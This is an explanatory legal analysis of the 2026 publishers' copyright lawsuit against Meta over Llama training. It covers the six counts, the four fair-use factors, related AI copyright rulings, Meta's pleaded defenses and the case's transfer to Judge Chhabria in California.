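# Meta's fair-use defense in the publishers' lawsuit over Llama training

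## The lawsuit and the law of fair use

Elsevier v. Meta is a proposed class action over the books and journal articles that Meta used to train its Llama language models. Five publishers and the novelist Scott Turow filed it in the federal court in Manhattan on May 5, 2026. They accuse Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of copying millions of copyrighted works without permission, many of them from pirate websites. The case is now in the federal court for Northern California. On October 22, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that it is related to Kadrey v. Meta, a 2023 suit by other authors over Llama's training, according to *Judge Chhabria rules the publishers' transferred suit against Meta is related* (2026), from the news site PayAuthors. The central legal issue is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some unlicensed copying.

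### The parties, the models and the six counts

Of the five publishers, Elsevier publishes scientific and medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *Cell*. Cengage and McGraw Hill sell textbooks, and Hachette and Macmillan publish general fiction and nonfiction. Turow writes legal thrillers such as *Presumed Innocent*, and his company, S.C.R.I.B.E., is a plaintiff because it owns the copyrights in his books. Publishers can sue in their own names because authors usually give them exclusive rights to reproduce and distribute a work. In *Major Publishers Challenge AI Training Practices in Landmark Copyright Suit Against Meta*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, Batliner (2026) calls this the first AI copyright case that major publishing houses have brought.

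The plaintiffs also want to represent everyone else who owns a registered copyright in a book or journal article that Meta copied in the same ways. To do so, they need the court's approval, which is called class certification.

Llama, short for "Large Language Model Meta AI", is a family of programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and write text in response to users' requests. Meta released the first version in February 2023 and has since added Llama to its apps and AI glasses. The plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) covers every version from Llama 1 to Llama 4, as well as Code Llama and Muse Spark, a Meta model that does not carry the Llama name.

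That breadth matters because the plaintiffs allege that Meta copied the training texts again for each new model. But their allegations are more detailed for some models than for others. The specific allegations about where Meta obtained pirated books cover 2022 to 2024. The plaintiffs mention Muse Spark once, in a footnote, and don't separately describe what Meta trained it on.

The complaint has six counts. Each is a separate legal claim that the plaintiffs can win or lose independently of most of the others.

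| Count | Alleged act | Provision of Title 17 | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Copying by torrenting | § 106(1) | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| II | Copying through web scrapes | § 106(1) | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| III | Copying in training | § 106(1) | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| IV | Distribution by torrenting | § 106(3) | Meta and Zuckerberg |
| V | Contributory infringement through Meta's torrenting | § 106(1) and (3) | Zuckerberg |
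| VI | Removal of copyright management information | § 1202(b) | Meta |

Section 106 gives a copyright owner exclusive rights, including the right to reproduce the work, in subsection (1), and the right to distribute copies of it, in subsection (3). Contributory infringement means knowingly encouraging or helping someone else to infringe. The plaintiffs offer Count V as a fallback in case the court finds that Zuckerberg did not infringe directly under Counts I and IV.

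Count VI is a different kind of claim, about the removal of copyright management information (CMI), the identifying details attached to a work, such as its title, author and copyright notice. Section 1202(b), added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids people to remove CMI if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement.

The plaintiffs ask for damages, an injunction against further infringement and the supervised destruction of the infringing copies. They also want Meta to identify the works it used to train its models.

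### One textbook's path through the process

The plaintiffs name 27 sample works, including *Calculus: Early Transcendentals* by James Stewart, a bestselling textbook that Cengage publishes. They allege that Meta copied every sample work in several ways, but they do not document how each book moved through Meta's systems. The account below applies their general description of the process to Stewart's textbook, and all of it is allegation.

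**Download.** The book starts as a file in a shadow library, an online collection that distributes books or articles without permission. Meta allegedly fetched such files by torrenting, in which software collects pieces of a file from many other users over the BitTorrent protocol and reassembles them into a complete copy. Count I covers the making of that copy. BitTorrent software normally uploads pieces to other users while it downloads, and the plaintiffs allege that Meta left this default on. If Meta uploaded pieces of Stewart's book, those uploads fall under Count IV. Count V also rests on the torrenting, since the plaintiffs say that Zuckerberg personally authorized it.

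The textbook could also have reached Meta in a web scrape, a bulk copy of the text of many web pages. According to the complaint, the scrapes that Meta used include books from pirate sites and from behind the paywalls of subscription libraries. Downloading one of these scrapes is the basis of Count II. A single book can therefore support two claims over copying that took place before any training. Each claim needs its own proof, because a book's presence in a shadow library does not show that it was also in a scrape.

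Meta then stores the file on its servers. No count targets the storage itself, because the reproduction right covers making a copy, not keeping one. Meta's later use of the file still bears on Count I, because a court weighing fair use will consider the purpose of the downloaded copy.

To clean the data before training, Meta's engineers allegedly copied files from long-term storage into training directories and working memory, and saved new versions without headers, page images or formatting. The plaintiffs claim that each new version that keeps the book's text is another unauthorized copy, and they include these copies in Count III. In Count VI, they allege that Meta also ran scripts at this stage to delete copyright notices and similar details from the beginning and end of works it had torrented from LibGen, one of the largest shadow libraries.

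**Tokenization and training.** Software next cuts the text into passages and converts them into tokens, the small units (typically words or characters) that a language model processes. This produces a machine-readable copy of the book. During training, the system repeatedly loads the tokens into memory and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it will write. The plaintiffs include all of this in Count III as well. Some of the copies in memory may be too brief to qualify legally as copies, since the Copyright Act requires more than a transitory duration, but the saved versions would be enough to support the count.

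The plaintiffs report that when they gave Llama two short sentences from Stewart's textbook, it continued almost word for word, producing a passage of about 200 words that included the book's four examples of a function: the area of a circle, the world's population, the cost of mailing an envelope and the movement of the ground in an earthquake. By contrast, the evidence in Kadrey showed that Llama could reproduce only 50 tokens of the authors' works, according to the trade magazine article *Elsevier joins suit against Meta over use of copyrighted research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

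The comparison is suggestive, but the plaintiffs do not say which Llama model produced the passage. The passage also comes from the first section of a very popular textbook, which people have probably copied onto many web pages, so Llama may well reproduce much less of an ordinary book.

The plaintiffs use the calculus passage, and others like it, as evidence that the model retained their text and that its output can replace their books in the market. These passages therefore matter for fair use, but the plaintiffs do not allege in any of the six counts that the output itself is the infringement, and no claim for damages is based directly on it.

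Meta needs an answer for each stage covered by a count, and its answers can differ. It can deny an act, for example by disputing that it uploaded a particular book, or it can admit the act and defend it as fair use. A successful fair-use defense at one stage does not automatically extend to the next, as two rulings from the Northern California court show.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training was fair use. He also ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to keep pirated copies in a permanent general-purpose library, and left that part of the case for trial, according to *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026), an article by the law firm Willkie. The parties later settled.

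Kadrey had a similarly mixed outcome. Meta won on training that same month, but the claim that it had distributed the authors' books while torrenting survived. Judge Chhabria told the authors' lawyers at a November 2025 hearing that this was their only remaining claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025).

Counts V and VI partly depend on the others. Zuckerberg cannot be liable for contributing to an infringement that did not happen, so Count V fails if Meta's torrenting was lawful. Count VI requires a link between the missing notices and some infringement, which is harder to show if the copying was fair use.

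### The four factors of section 107

The exclusive rights in section 106 are not absolute. Congress made them subject to a series of limits, of which fair use is the most litigated, according to CALI's *Chapter 12*, part of a copyright casebook. Section 107 provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", in the official text on govinfo, and gives examples such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. A use that resembles one of the examples does not qualify automatically, and a use that is missing from the list, as AI training is, may still qualify. In either case the court has to consider four factors, which FindLaw's *Limitations on exclusive rights* sets out in full:

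1. "the purpose and character of the use", including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education
2. what kind of work the defendant copied
3. "the amount and substantiality of the portion used", compared with the whole work
4. the effect of the use on the work's "potential market" or its value

Under the first factor, courts mainly ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original's. A critic who quotes a novel to review it has a different purpose from the novelist, which favors fair use. A commercial motive weighs against fair use but does not settle the matter. Both California judges found the training of language models highly transformative, and Batliner notes that Alsup called it "spectacularly" so. But a court can ask the question separately for each act, and sending pieces of a textbook to strangers over BitTorrent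 has a different purpose from adjusting a model's parameters.

The second factor favors owners of creative works over owners of factual ones, because copyright protects expression but not facts. This could matter more in Elsevier v. Meta than in Kadrey, where the plaintiffs mostly wrote fiction. The publishers' sample works include novels for adults and children, a barbering manual, and a paper on liver cancer. Meta's position on this factor is probably somewhat stronger for the paper than for the novels. The difference is one of degree, because research articles also contain protected expression in how their authors explain and arrange the material.

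Under the third factor, courts consider both how much of a work was copied and whether that amount was reasonable for the purpose. The plaintiffs allege that Meta copied whole works, which seems to weigh against Meta. But a company that trains a model to handle long texts has an argument for using complete books. The argument is weaker for any step that the training did not need.

The fourth factor concerns harm to the copyright owner. The word "potential" extends it beyond lost sales to include markets that the owner could reasonably expect to develop. The plaintiffs allege lost sales, lost fees for licensing books as training data, and competition from what Llama writes. The last includes market dilution, the theory that a model can hurt authors by flooding the market with competing works even if none of them copies a particular book. The two California judges who found fair use disagreed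 over how to analyze this factor, which is one reason their rulings together give Meta less support than the matching results suggest.

In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music (1994), the Supreme Court told judges to explore all four factors and weigh the results together in light of copyright's purposes. There is no formula for this, so a defendant can lose on two factors and still win the case, and a strong result on one factor can make another harder to win. Courts may also consider other circumstances. Wiki Law School's *Copyright Law/Fair Use and Other Exemptions from the Exclusive Rights* repeats a common description of fair use as "an equitable rule of reason", under which each case depends on its own facts.

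*Kadrey* shows how one fair-use factor can affect another. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), Judge Chhabria found Meta's use so transformative that the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had little evidence of such harm, and they lost.

### The burden of proof and summary judgment

Fair use is an affirmative defense. The plaintiffs first have to show that they own valid copyrights and that Meta did something only the owner may do. Meta then has to plead and prove that its use was fair. Troutman's *Judges Take Divergent Paths to Find AI Training "Fair Use"* (2025), another law firm's analysis, describes the companies in both California rulings as having met their burden on the claims they won.

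In practice, putting the burden of proof on the defendant protects plaintiffs less than it seems to. Meta had to prove fair use in Kadrey, yet the authors lost largely because they "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution", in Chhabria's words as Batliner quotes them. Chhabria ruled on summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the material facts are not in genuine dispute. Once a defendant has supported its defense with evidence, the other side needs evidence of its own, not just a plausible theory of harm, to create a dispute. The publishers would need such evidence on a similar motion, and they have sales and licensing records of a kind that the thirteen individual authors did not.

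Courts often decide fair use at this stage because the parties frequently agree on what the defendant copied and argue only about whether the law allows it. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the Supreme Court treated fair use as a mixed question of law and fact, in which a jury may resolve disputed facts but the judge decides whether those facts amount to fair use. A jury therefore has little to do when no important facts are in dispute.

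An earlier ruling is possible but less common. On a motion to dismiss, which comes near the start of a case, the judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and a complaint rarely contains everything needed to weigh the four factors. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), both sides finished exchanging evidence before filing competing motions for partial summary judgment on the fair use defense.

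The publishers have asked for a jury trial, and a jury could still hear much of their case. Meta's purpose in training Llama may be largely undisputed, but expert witnesses tend to disagree on questions like how Llama's output affects textbook sales. A judge could rule for Meta on Count III without a trial and still send the torrenting claims to a jury.

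## Meta's public statement and the rulings it relies on

On the day the publishers sued, news outlets carried a short statement from a Meta spokesperson. The spokesperson said that AI "is powering transformative innovations, productivity and creativity for individuals and companies", and that courts "have rightly found" that training on copyrighted works "can qualify as fair use". The statement ended with "We will fight this lawsuit aggressively." Tolomia (2026), in *Major publishers sued Meta for pirating millions of books*, reported both sentences for the business site Quartz. Italie (2026), in *James Patterson, Biden publishers say Mark Zuckerberg 'personally authorized' copyright infringement*, quoted most of the same words for the Associated Press, and Fortune ran the story. Italie dates the statement to Monday, May 4, the day before the publishers filed, so either Meta knew the suit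 was coming or the date is wrong.

### What Meta claimed

Meta's promise to fight suggested that it had no immediate plan to settle, as Anthropic had agreed to do in Bartz for $1.5 billion, but the promise is not a legal argument. The rest of the statement combines a claim about the value of AI with a claim about the law, and the word "transformative" makes the two sound more closely connected than they are.

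In fair-use law, "transformative" describes a particular use of a particular work, not a technology's effect on how people live or work. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the federal appeals court in New York held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists was not fair use, even though photocopiers had changed office work everywhere. The Supreme Court said in Campbell that parody has an obvious claim to be transformative, and a parody of a pop song has very little effect on the wider world.

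Evidence that Llama makes people more productive would not show that Meta's copying was transformative in the legal sense. It could still help Meta under the fourth fair-use factor, because in Google v. Oracle the Supreme Court also considered how the public benefited from the copying.

Meta's claim about the courts is carefully worded. A single favorable ruling is enough to make it true that training "can qualify" as fair use, whereas saying that training "is" fair use would be a claim about every company, model and book. Police can lawfully search a house without a warrant in some emergencies, but that fact alone doesn't justify a particular search. Similarly, Meta would have to show that its own training on these publishers' works meets the fair-use test.

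The spokesperson also spoke only of training, which is the subject of just one of the six counts.

Maria Pallante, president of the Association of American Publishers and a former head of the US Copyright Office, focused on where the books came from, saying that "tech companies prioritize pirate sites over scholarship and imagination", according to Tolomia. She did not deny in that remark that training can be fair use, and nothing Meta's spokesperson said in the quoted sentences denied that the company had used pirate sites. A judge could accept both sides' points, as Judge Alsup more or less did in Bartz.

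### The rulings for and against AI companies

US courts have issued only a handful of fair-use rulings on AI training. These are the main ones:

| Ruling | Court | Material copied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February 11, 2025 | Federal trial court, Delaware | 2,243 summaries from the legal database Westlaw | Not fair use |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 23, 2025 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Authors' books, including pirated copies | Fair use for training; not for a permanent library of pirated books, on the evidence so far |
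| Kadrey v. Meta, June 25, 2025 | Federal trial court, Northern California | Thirteen authors' books, including pirated copies | Fair use for training and for the downloads that fed it |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 29, 2026 | Federal appeals court, Third Circuit | The same Westlaw summaries | Not fair use; trial ruling affirmed |

When Meta made its statement in May 2026, two trial judges had found training to be fair use and one had not. These rulings are enough to support Meta's claim that training "can qualify" as fair use. They are also why Tolomia describes the courts' conclusions as conflicting.

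Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* favors Meta on training, but he noted that the authors had not accused Anthropic of giving Claude's users infringing copies of their books, and said that they would have had a different case if Anthropic had done so. The calculus passage could help the publishers distinguish their case from *Bartz*, even though they bring no claim over Llama's output.

The technology blog Techdirt summed up Judge Alsup's view of pirate libraries in a headline as "Not So Much" (*Judge Alsup*, 2025). He called piracy of books that a company could have bought "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately used the copies for training and then discarded them. But he added that he did not need to decide the case on that rule, as Meta (2026) later pointed out in a brief in Kadrey. In August 2025 Alsup said that the evidence about Anthropic's use of its library was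 still unclear, and that the company could try to prove fair use at trial. The case settled before a jury heard that evidence.

Of these rulings, *Kadrey* seems to help Meta most, since it concerns the same company and the same family of models. But Judge Chhabria also did the most to limit his ruling. He wrote that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful. He thought the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had failed to build a record for the right one. He also expected that training generative AI on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that companies would generally have to pay for the works.

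Citing Kadrey as a finding that training Llama is legal would therefore be misleading. PayAuthors' headline more accurately describes it as a ruling on "these thirteen authors' books" and on a record with no evidence of market harm. Meta's spokesperson did not overstate the ruling, but it would be wrong to conclude from the statement that the courts have already cleared Llama.

The ruling against the AI startup Ross Intelligence came first and concerned a different kind of product. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers use to search court opinions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion.

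Ross needed examples of good and bad answers to train its program, so it hired a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they labeled "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross converted the memos into machine-readable form and trained its program on them. The finished search engine returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, so its users never saw the headnotes.

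In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* (Bibas, 2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas revised his 2023 opinion in the case and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on fair use. He compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the underlying opinions, and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that the memo writers had copied 2,243 of them.

Bibas also wrote that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Generative AI, such as Llama, writes new text, while Ross's program only found existing text. A commentary on the ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), objects that he explained little about why this difference should matter.

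The Third Circuit agreed with him. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for a three-judge panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor. Ross ran advertisements comparing its service and prices with Westlaw's, and some law firms switched. She too noted that the program was not generative.

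Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports wide access to authors' work, calls the decision "a disservice to fair use" in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) and argues that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as protected.

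The Ross ruling is a problem for Meta because a company lost over training even though its product never showed users the copied text. Meta can distinguish the case on the ground that Ross copied from one database to build a direct competitor to it, whereas Meta built a general-purpose model from a vast range of text. The publishers can answer that Llama also writes textbook explanations and fiction that compete with their books, but they will have to prove it. Copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test how far the Third Circuit's reasoning extends, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

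### Cases still undecided in New York and California

Two pending disputes over generative AI could soon change the picture more than Ross did.

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation, a group of copyright suits over the models behind ChatGPT. The defendants have asked for summary judgment, relying partly on Kadrey and Bartz. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, said the defendants were wrong to rely on those rulings. It argued that AI training does not serve a transformative purpose, that a robust market for training licenses already exists, and that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

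The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues in *AI and Copyrights* that training is fair use and calls the litigation "the latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the dispute. The motions were still undecided when CCIA published this on November 3, 2026. A ruling from Stein would probably be more relevant to Meta than Ross is, because it would concern large language models that write text.

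The music publishers' case against Anthropic is in the same court as Elsevier v. Meta, but before a different judge. Universal, Concord and ABKCO accuse Anthropic of infringing the lyrics to 499 songs by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to rule that neither use is fair. Anthropic filed its own motion in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) summarizes the company's argument that training on the lyrics was fair use and that its users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in the output.

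At an all-day hearing in October, Lee seemed open to the fair-use defense of training and said that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At another hearing later that month, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Judges often test both sides at hearings, so neither set of remarks is a reliable guide to how she will rule.

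In early November, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). The decision seems to belong to a separate, second suit, and it was not a ruling on fair use.

### What Kadrey means for other plaintiffs

Federal trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their own region, which for California is the Ninth Circuit. Other rulings, including those of fellow trial judges, may be persuasive but are not binding. Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about market harm within two days of Alsup's ruling, although both sat in the same district. The Third Circuit's decision in Ross binds trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but Chhabria is free to reject its reasoning.

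A procedural rule lets a judge revise an order at any time before the final judgment, and Bibas used it in Ross to abandon his own earlier view. Kadrey had no final judgment either as of June 2026, because other claims were still open.

Another reason Kadrey does not settle the publishers' case is that a judgment normally binds only the parties to it. Kadrey was not a certified class action when Chhabria ruled, and he said the decision affected the rights of the thirteen authors, not those of the many others whose works Meta had used. The five publishers and Turow were not plaintiffs, so they can argue every part of fair use again, with their own evidence.

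Kadrey still has practical value for Meta because the publishers' case is now before Chhabria, who will presumably start from his own reasoning. He has already rejected some arguments that the publishers might want to use. For example, the Kadrey authors cited Atari v. Nintendo, a 1992 appeals court decision, for the principle that only someone with an authorized copy can claim fair use. Chhabria concluded that the Atari court had read too much into earlier cases. But he also told the authors that market dilution could have been a winning argument, and the publishers can use that advice, which the authors did not have when they prepared their case.

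### The Kadrey authors' request for an early appeal

In June 2026 the Kadrey authors asked Chhabria to let them appeal part of his ruling to the Ninth Circuit right away. They include Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz and Laura Lippman, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that they told him judges had already ruled differently on a novel question.

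Normally a party can appeal only after the final judgment. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), a trial judge can make an exception if the order meets three requirements:

- It involves a controlling question of law.
- There is substantial ground for difference of opinion on that question.
- An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation.

The appeals court must then agree to take the case. Ross reached the Third Circuit by this route, after both sides asked for it.

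The authors wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide only whether downloading pirated works can ever be fair use, and they reserved the market issues for a later appeal. Their main evidence that judges disagreed was Alsup's remark that piracy is "irredeemably infringing", which is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's view that the downloading was fair because the training was.

Meta opposed the request on June 22, arguing that it met none of the requirements. On the first requirement, Meta said that section 1292(b) covers pure questions of law, whereas Chhabria had applied settled law to particular facts. It quoted the Supreme Court's warning in Campbell that fair use "is not to be simplified with bright-line rules".

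Meta denied that the two California judges had disagreed about the law. Anthropic had built a general-purpose library and kept books that it no longer planned to train on, while the undisputed evidence in Kadrey was that Meta had used the authors' books only to research, develop and train its models. Meta also noted that judges in the district rarely treat a split between trial courts as enough to justify an early appeal. Meta is right that Alsup left his broad rule undecided, but he stated it in strong terms, and it is hard to believe that he would have approved Meta's downloads as readily as Chhabria did.

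Most of Meta's remaining points were about timing. The authors had waited nearly a year to ask and had not requested a pause in the rest of the case. Four related cases were also moving forward before Chhabria, so an appeal on one narrow issue could overlap with later appeals and might be nearly irrelevant by the time the Ninth Circuit decided it. The authors had suggested that an appellate ruling would encourage a settlement. Meta replied that the settlement value of a proposed class action depends mostly on whether the judge will certify a class, and that Chhabria had expressed doubts about certifying one.

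Meta acknowledged in a footnote that a year earlier, in July 2025, it had argued that an early appeal made sense as long as Chhabria paused the remaining claims. It said it had changed its position because the related cases had since been filed and the authors no longer wanted a pause. Both explanations are reasonable, but Meta also had an obvious interest in keeping a favorable ruling away from the Ninth Circuit while other plaintiffs were suing it.

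Parts of this brief could be awkward for Meta in the publishers' case. Meta told Chhabria that "[d]ifferent facts produce different fair use outcomes" and that the related cases might develop different factual records from Kadrey's. The publishers can quote both points if Meta later treats Kadrey as decisive. Meta also called market dilution a novel theory that could deserve an appeal, so it seems to expect a serious fight over the issue on which the Kadrey authors had no evidence.

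It is unclear whether Chhabria granted the request. If he refused it, the authors cannot appeal until there is a final judgment. Law360 described Ross as the first appellate ruling on AI training, which implies that the Ninth Circuit had not decided the question by late September 2026. Unless it has ruled since, Chhabria will have no direct guidance from his own appeals court when he considers Meta's defense against the publishers.

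## Meta's filings in the case and the move to California

Meta has so far argued fair use against the publishers only in public statements. Its main filing in Elsevier v. Meta is a June 26, 2026 motion to transfer the case from the court in Manhattan to Northern California. Because the motion is about which court should hear the case, Meta did not have to defend the training of Llama in it.

As of early December 2026, neither Meta nor Zuckerberg appears to have moved to dismiss the complaint or filed an answer, the two usual responses. An answer admits or denies each allegation and lists the defendant's affirmative defenses. The move to California may explain why they haven't responded. When the parties in a similar suit, Hobbs v. Meta, agreed to move to California, they also agreed to cancel Meta's deadline for responding to the latest complaint and let the new court set another.

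Zuckerberg does not appear to have challenged the court's jurisdiction over him either. He might have had grounds to do so in New York, because a court generally needs some link between an out-of-state individual's own conduct and the court's state. A defendant can lose this objection by omitting it from a first response, but a transfer motion does not count as a first response. The move to California has probably made the question moot, since Meta runs its business from Menlo Park, in the California court's district.

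### The defenses Meta has pleaded in similar cases

Meta's answer in Hobbs is the nearest guide to its likely answer to the publishers. Two authors, Jeff Hobbs and A. Douglas Stone, brought that proposed class action in Manhattan in May 2026, less than three weeks after the publishers sued. Their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* names Meta, Zuckerberg, and two former leaders of Meta's AI research, Guillaume Lample and Joelle Pineau.

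On August 26 Meta admitted in its answer that it had downloaded data from LibGen, denied most of the other allegations and pleaded eleven affirmative defenses, according to PayAuthors' *Meta's answer in Hobbs v. Meta admits downloading LibGen* (2026). The authors suing Meta have since amended their complaint, so Meta may revise its defenses when it responds again.

PayAuthors counts the defenses but does not list them. Meta had also pleaded eleven in April, in a suit over Llama by Entrepreneur Media, which publishes *Entrepreneur* magazine and business books. The two lists are probably much the same, though Meta may have changed some items. In its answer to Entrepreneur Media, Meta (2026) pleaded that:

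1. Any copying it did to train and develop its models was fair use, as was anything else it did that section 106 reserves to copyright owners.
2. Some of the material may be unprotected, for example because it is in the public domain, or may lack a proper registration.
3. The plaintiff cannot sue over works or rights that it does not own, or without a real injury.
4. Meta had no reason to know that removing CMI would help or hide infringement, and the removal did neither and caused no concrete harm.
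5. Anything it uploaded while torrenting was too small to matter and gave nobody a usable copy.
6. The plaintiff may have forfeited its rights through "copyright misuse and unclean hands", for instance by copying other people's work or overstating what it owns.
7. Statutory damages out of proportion to the violation would breach the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
8. The plaintiff sued too late over anything that happened three or more years earlier.
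9. The plaintiff failed to take reasonable steps to limit its losses.
10. Meta did not commit the kind of deliberate act, called volitional conduct, that direct infringement requires.
11. Other people or later events caused any losses.

Lawyers tend to plead every defense they might need, because a defendant can lose one by omitting it. Some of the defenses Meta listed are not strictly affirmative defenses, since a plaintiff has to prove ownership and volitional conduct anyway. Meta noted that listing a point did not mean it accepted the burden of proving it.

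The fair-use defense is broader here than in Meta's press statement, which mentioned only training. It now extends to every right in section 106, including distribution, and so covers any uploading of books to other BitTorrent users. Even if the uploads were not fair use, Meta can argue that they were trivial. The volitional-conduct defense looks weak for downloads that Meta's engineers chose to make. It fits the uploads better because BitTorrent software uploads automatically, although a user can often limit or block this.

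The time limit could matter more against the publishers than its place in the list suggests. The Copyright Act gives an owner three years to sue after a claim accrues. The publishers filed on May 5, 2026, and allege that some of the downloading took place in 2022. Appeals courts in New York and California count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement or reasonably should have.

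Under that approach, the effect of the time limit depends largely on the source of the books. In the February 2023 paper that introduced Llama, Meta's researchers listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data. Meta could argue that publishers who read the paper had enough information to investigate more than three years before they sued. The argument is much weaker for LibGen, because Meta's use of it became widely known only when documents from Kadrey became public in early 2025. Meta has not yet raised the time limit in Elsevier v. Meta, but the transfer does not prevent it from doing so.

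### How the case moved to California

Under 28 U.S.C. § 1404(a), a federal judge may transfer a civil case "for the convenience of parties and witnesses, in the interest of justice". The judge first asks whether the plaintiff could have filed in the other court. This is rarely hard to show when Meta seeks a transfer to Northern California. In *Jawbone Innovations LLC v. Meta*, a patent case in Texas, neither side disputed that the plaintiff could have sued in Northern California, since Meta has a regular place of business in the Bay Area.

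The harder question is whether a transfer is justified. Judges in New York consider where the witnesses, documents and relevant events are, whether the court can compel reluctant witnesses to appear, and how efficiently each court could handle the case. They also give weight to the plaintiff's choice of court, and the party asking for a transfer must support it with clear and convincing evidence.

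Courts do not always grant Meta's requests to move cases. In Cogmedia v. Meta, another patent case, a Massachusetts judge refused to transfer the suit to Northern California, according to the intellectual property firm Finnegan. He found that Meta had not overcome the strong presumption in favor of the plaintiff's choice of court. Cogmedia was based in Massachusetts and had developed the disputed technology there.

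The publishers had a similar connection to New York, where Hachette, Macmillan and McGraw Hill have their headquarters. But courts often give less weight to the plaintiffs' choice of court in a proposed class action, because most members of the class may live elsewhere. And unlike in the Massachusetts case, the central events took place largely inside Meta, which is in California.

Meta's strongest argument for the move was the overlap with Kadrey. Both suits concern the same company, the same family of models and many of the same shadow libraries. Chhabria had been dealing with that subject for almost three years and was presiding over several other suits about it. A judge in Manhattan would have had to start from the beginning, and the two courts might have reached inconsistent conclusions about the same downloads.

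Authors Alliance's *Elsevier is Suing Meta For Whom?* (2026) judged Meta's case for transfer strong for this reason. In the group's view, the publishers chose their home court partly to raise Meta's costs, while Meta wanted lower costs, more control and a court it already knew. Those motives are plausible, but Authors Alliance is skeptical of the class action as a whole.

Meta's motion was slightly awkward in its timing, because four days earlier the company had stressed in Kadrey that the facts of the related cases might differ. The two positions are compatible, since cases can share witnesses and documents without sharing all their evidence. But because Meta relied on the overlap to get the case moved, it will find it harder to argue later that the publishers' evidence about its conduct has little to do with Kadrey.

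Judge P. Kevin Castel sent the case to California on September 25. The Hobbs authors then dropped their opposition to moving their own case. In a letter to their judge, they maintained there were strong reasons to stay in New York but agreed to leave "for reasons of efficiency", according to PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026). Their case left New York on October 5.

Transferring a case to another court does not determine which judge will hear it. The Northern District of California has a separate procedure, Civil Local Rule 3-12, for assigning related cases to the same judge. Cases are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property or events, and if having two judges would probably duplicate a lot of work or risk conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides whether they are related and, if so, normally takes over the later one. Entrepreneur Media used this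 procedure in its *Corrected Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2025) to bring its suit to Chhabria's attention.

The publishers, not Meta, asked for Judge Chhabria. In a motion on October 14, they said that both suits concern the training of Llama on pirated collections and the torrenting, and that Meta agreed the cases were related, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge Chhabria* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that they preferred him to his colleagues. Once they were in California they had little choice, because the local rule requires a party that knows of a related case to tell the court promptly.

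Chhabria granted the request on October 22. *Meta Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, a page by Keller Rohrback, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, now lists the case as 3:26-cv-11415-VC, which ends in Chhabria's initials. On October 28 he also took over Hobbs and two newer author suits, Older v. Meta and Sheard v. Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026).

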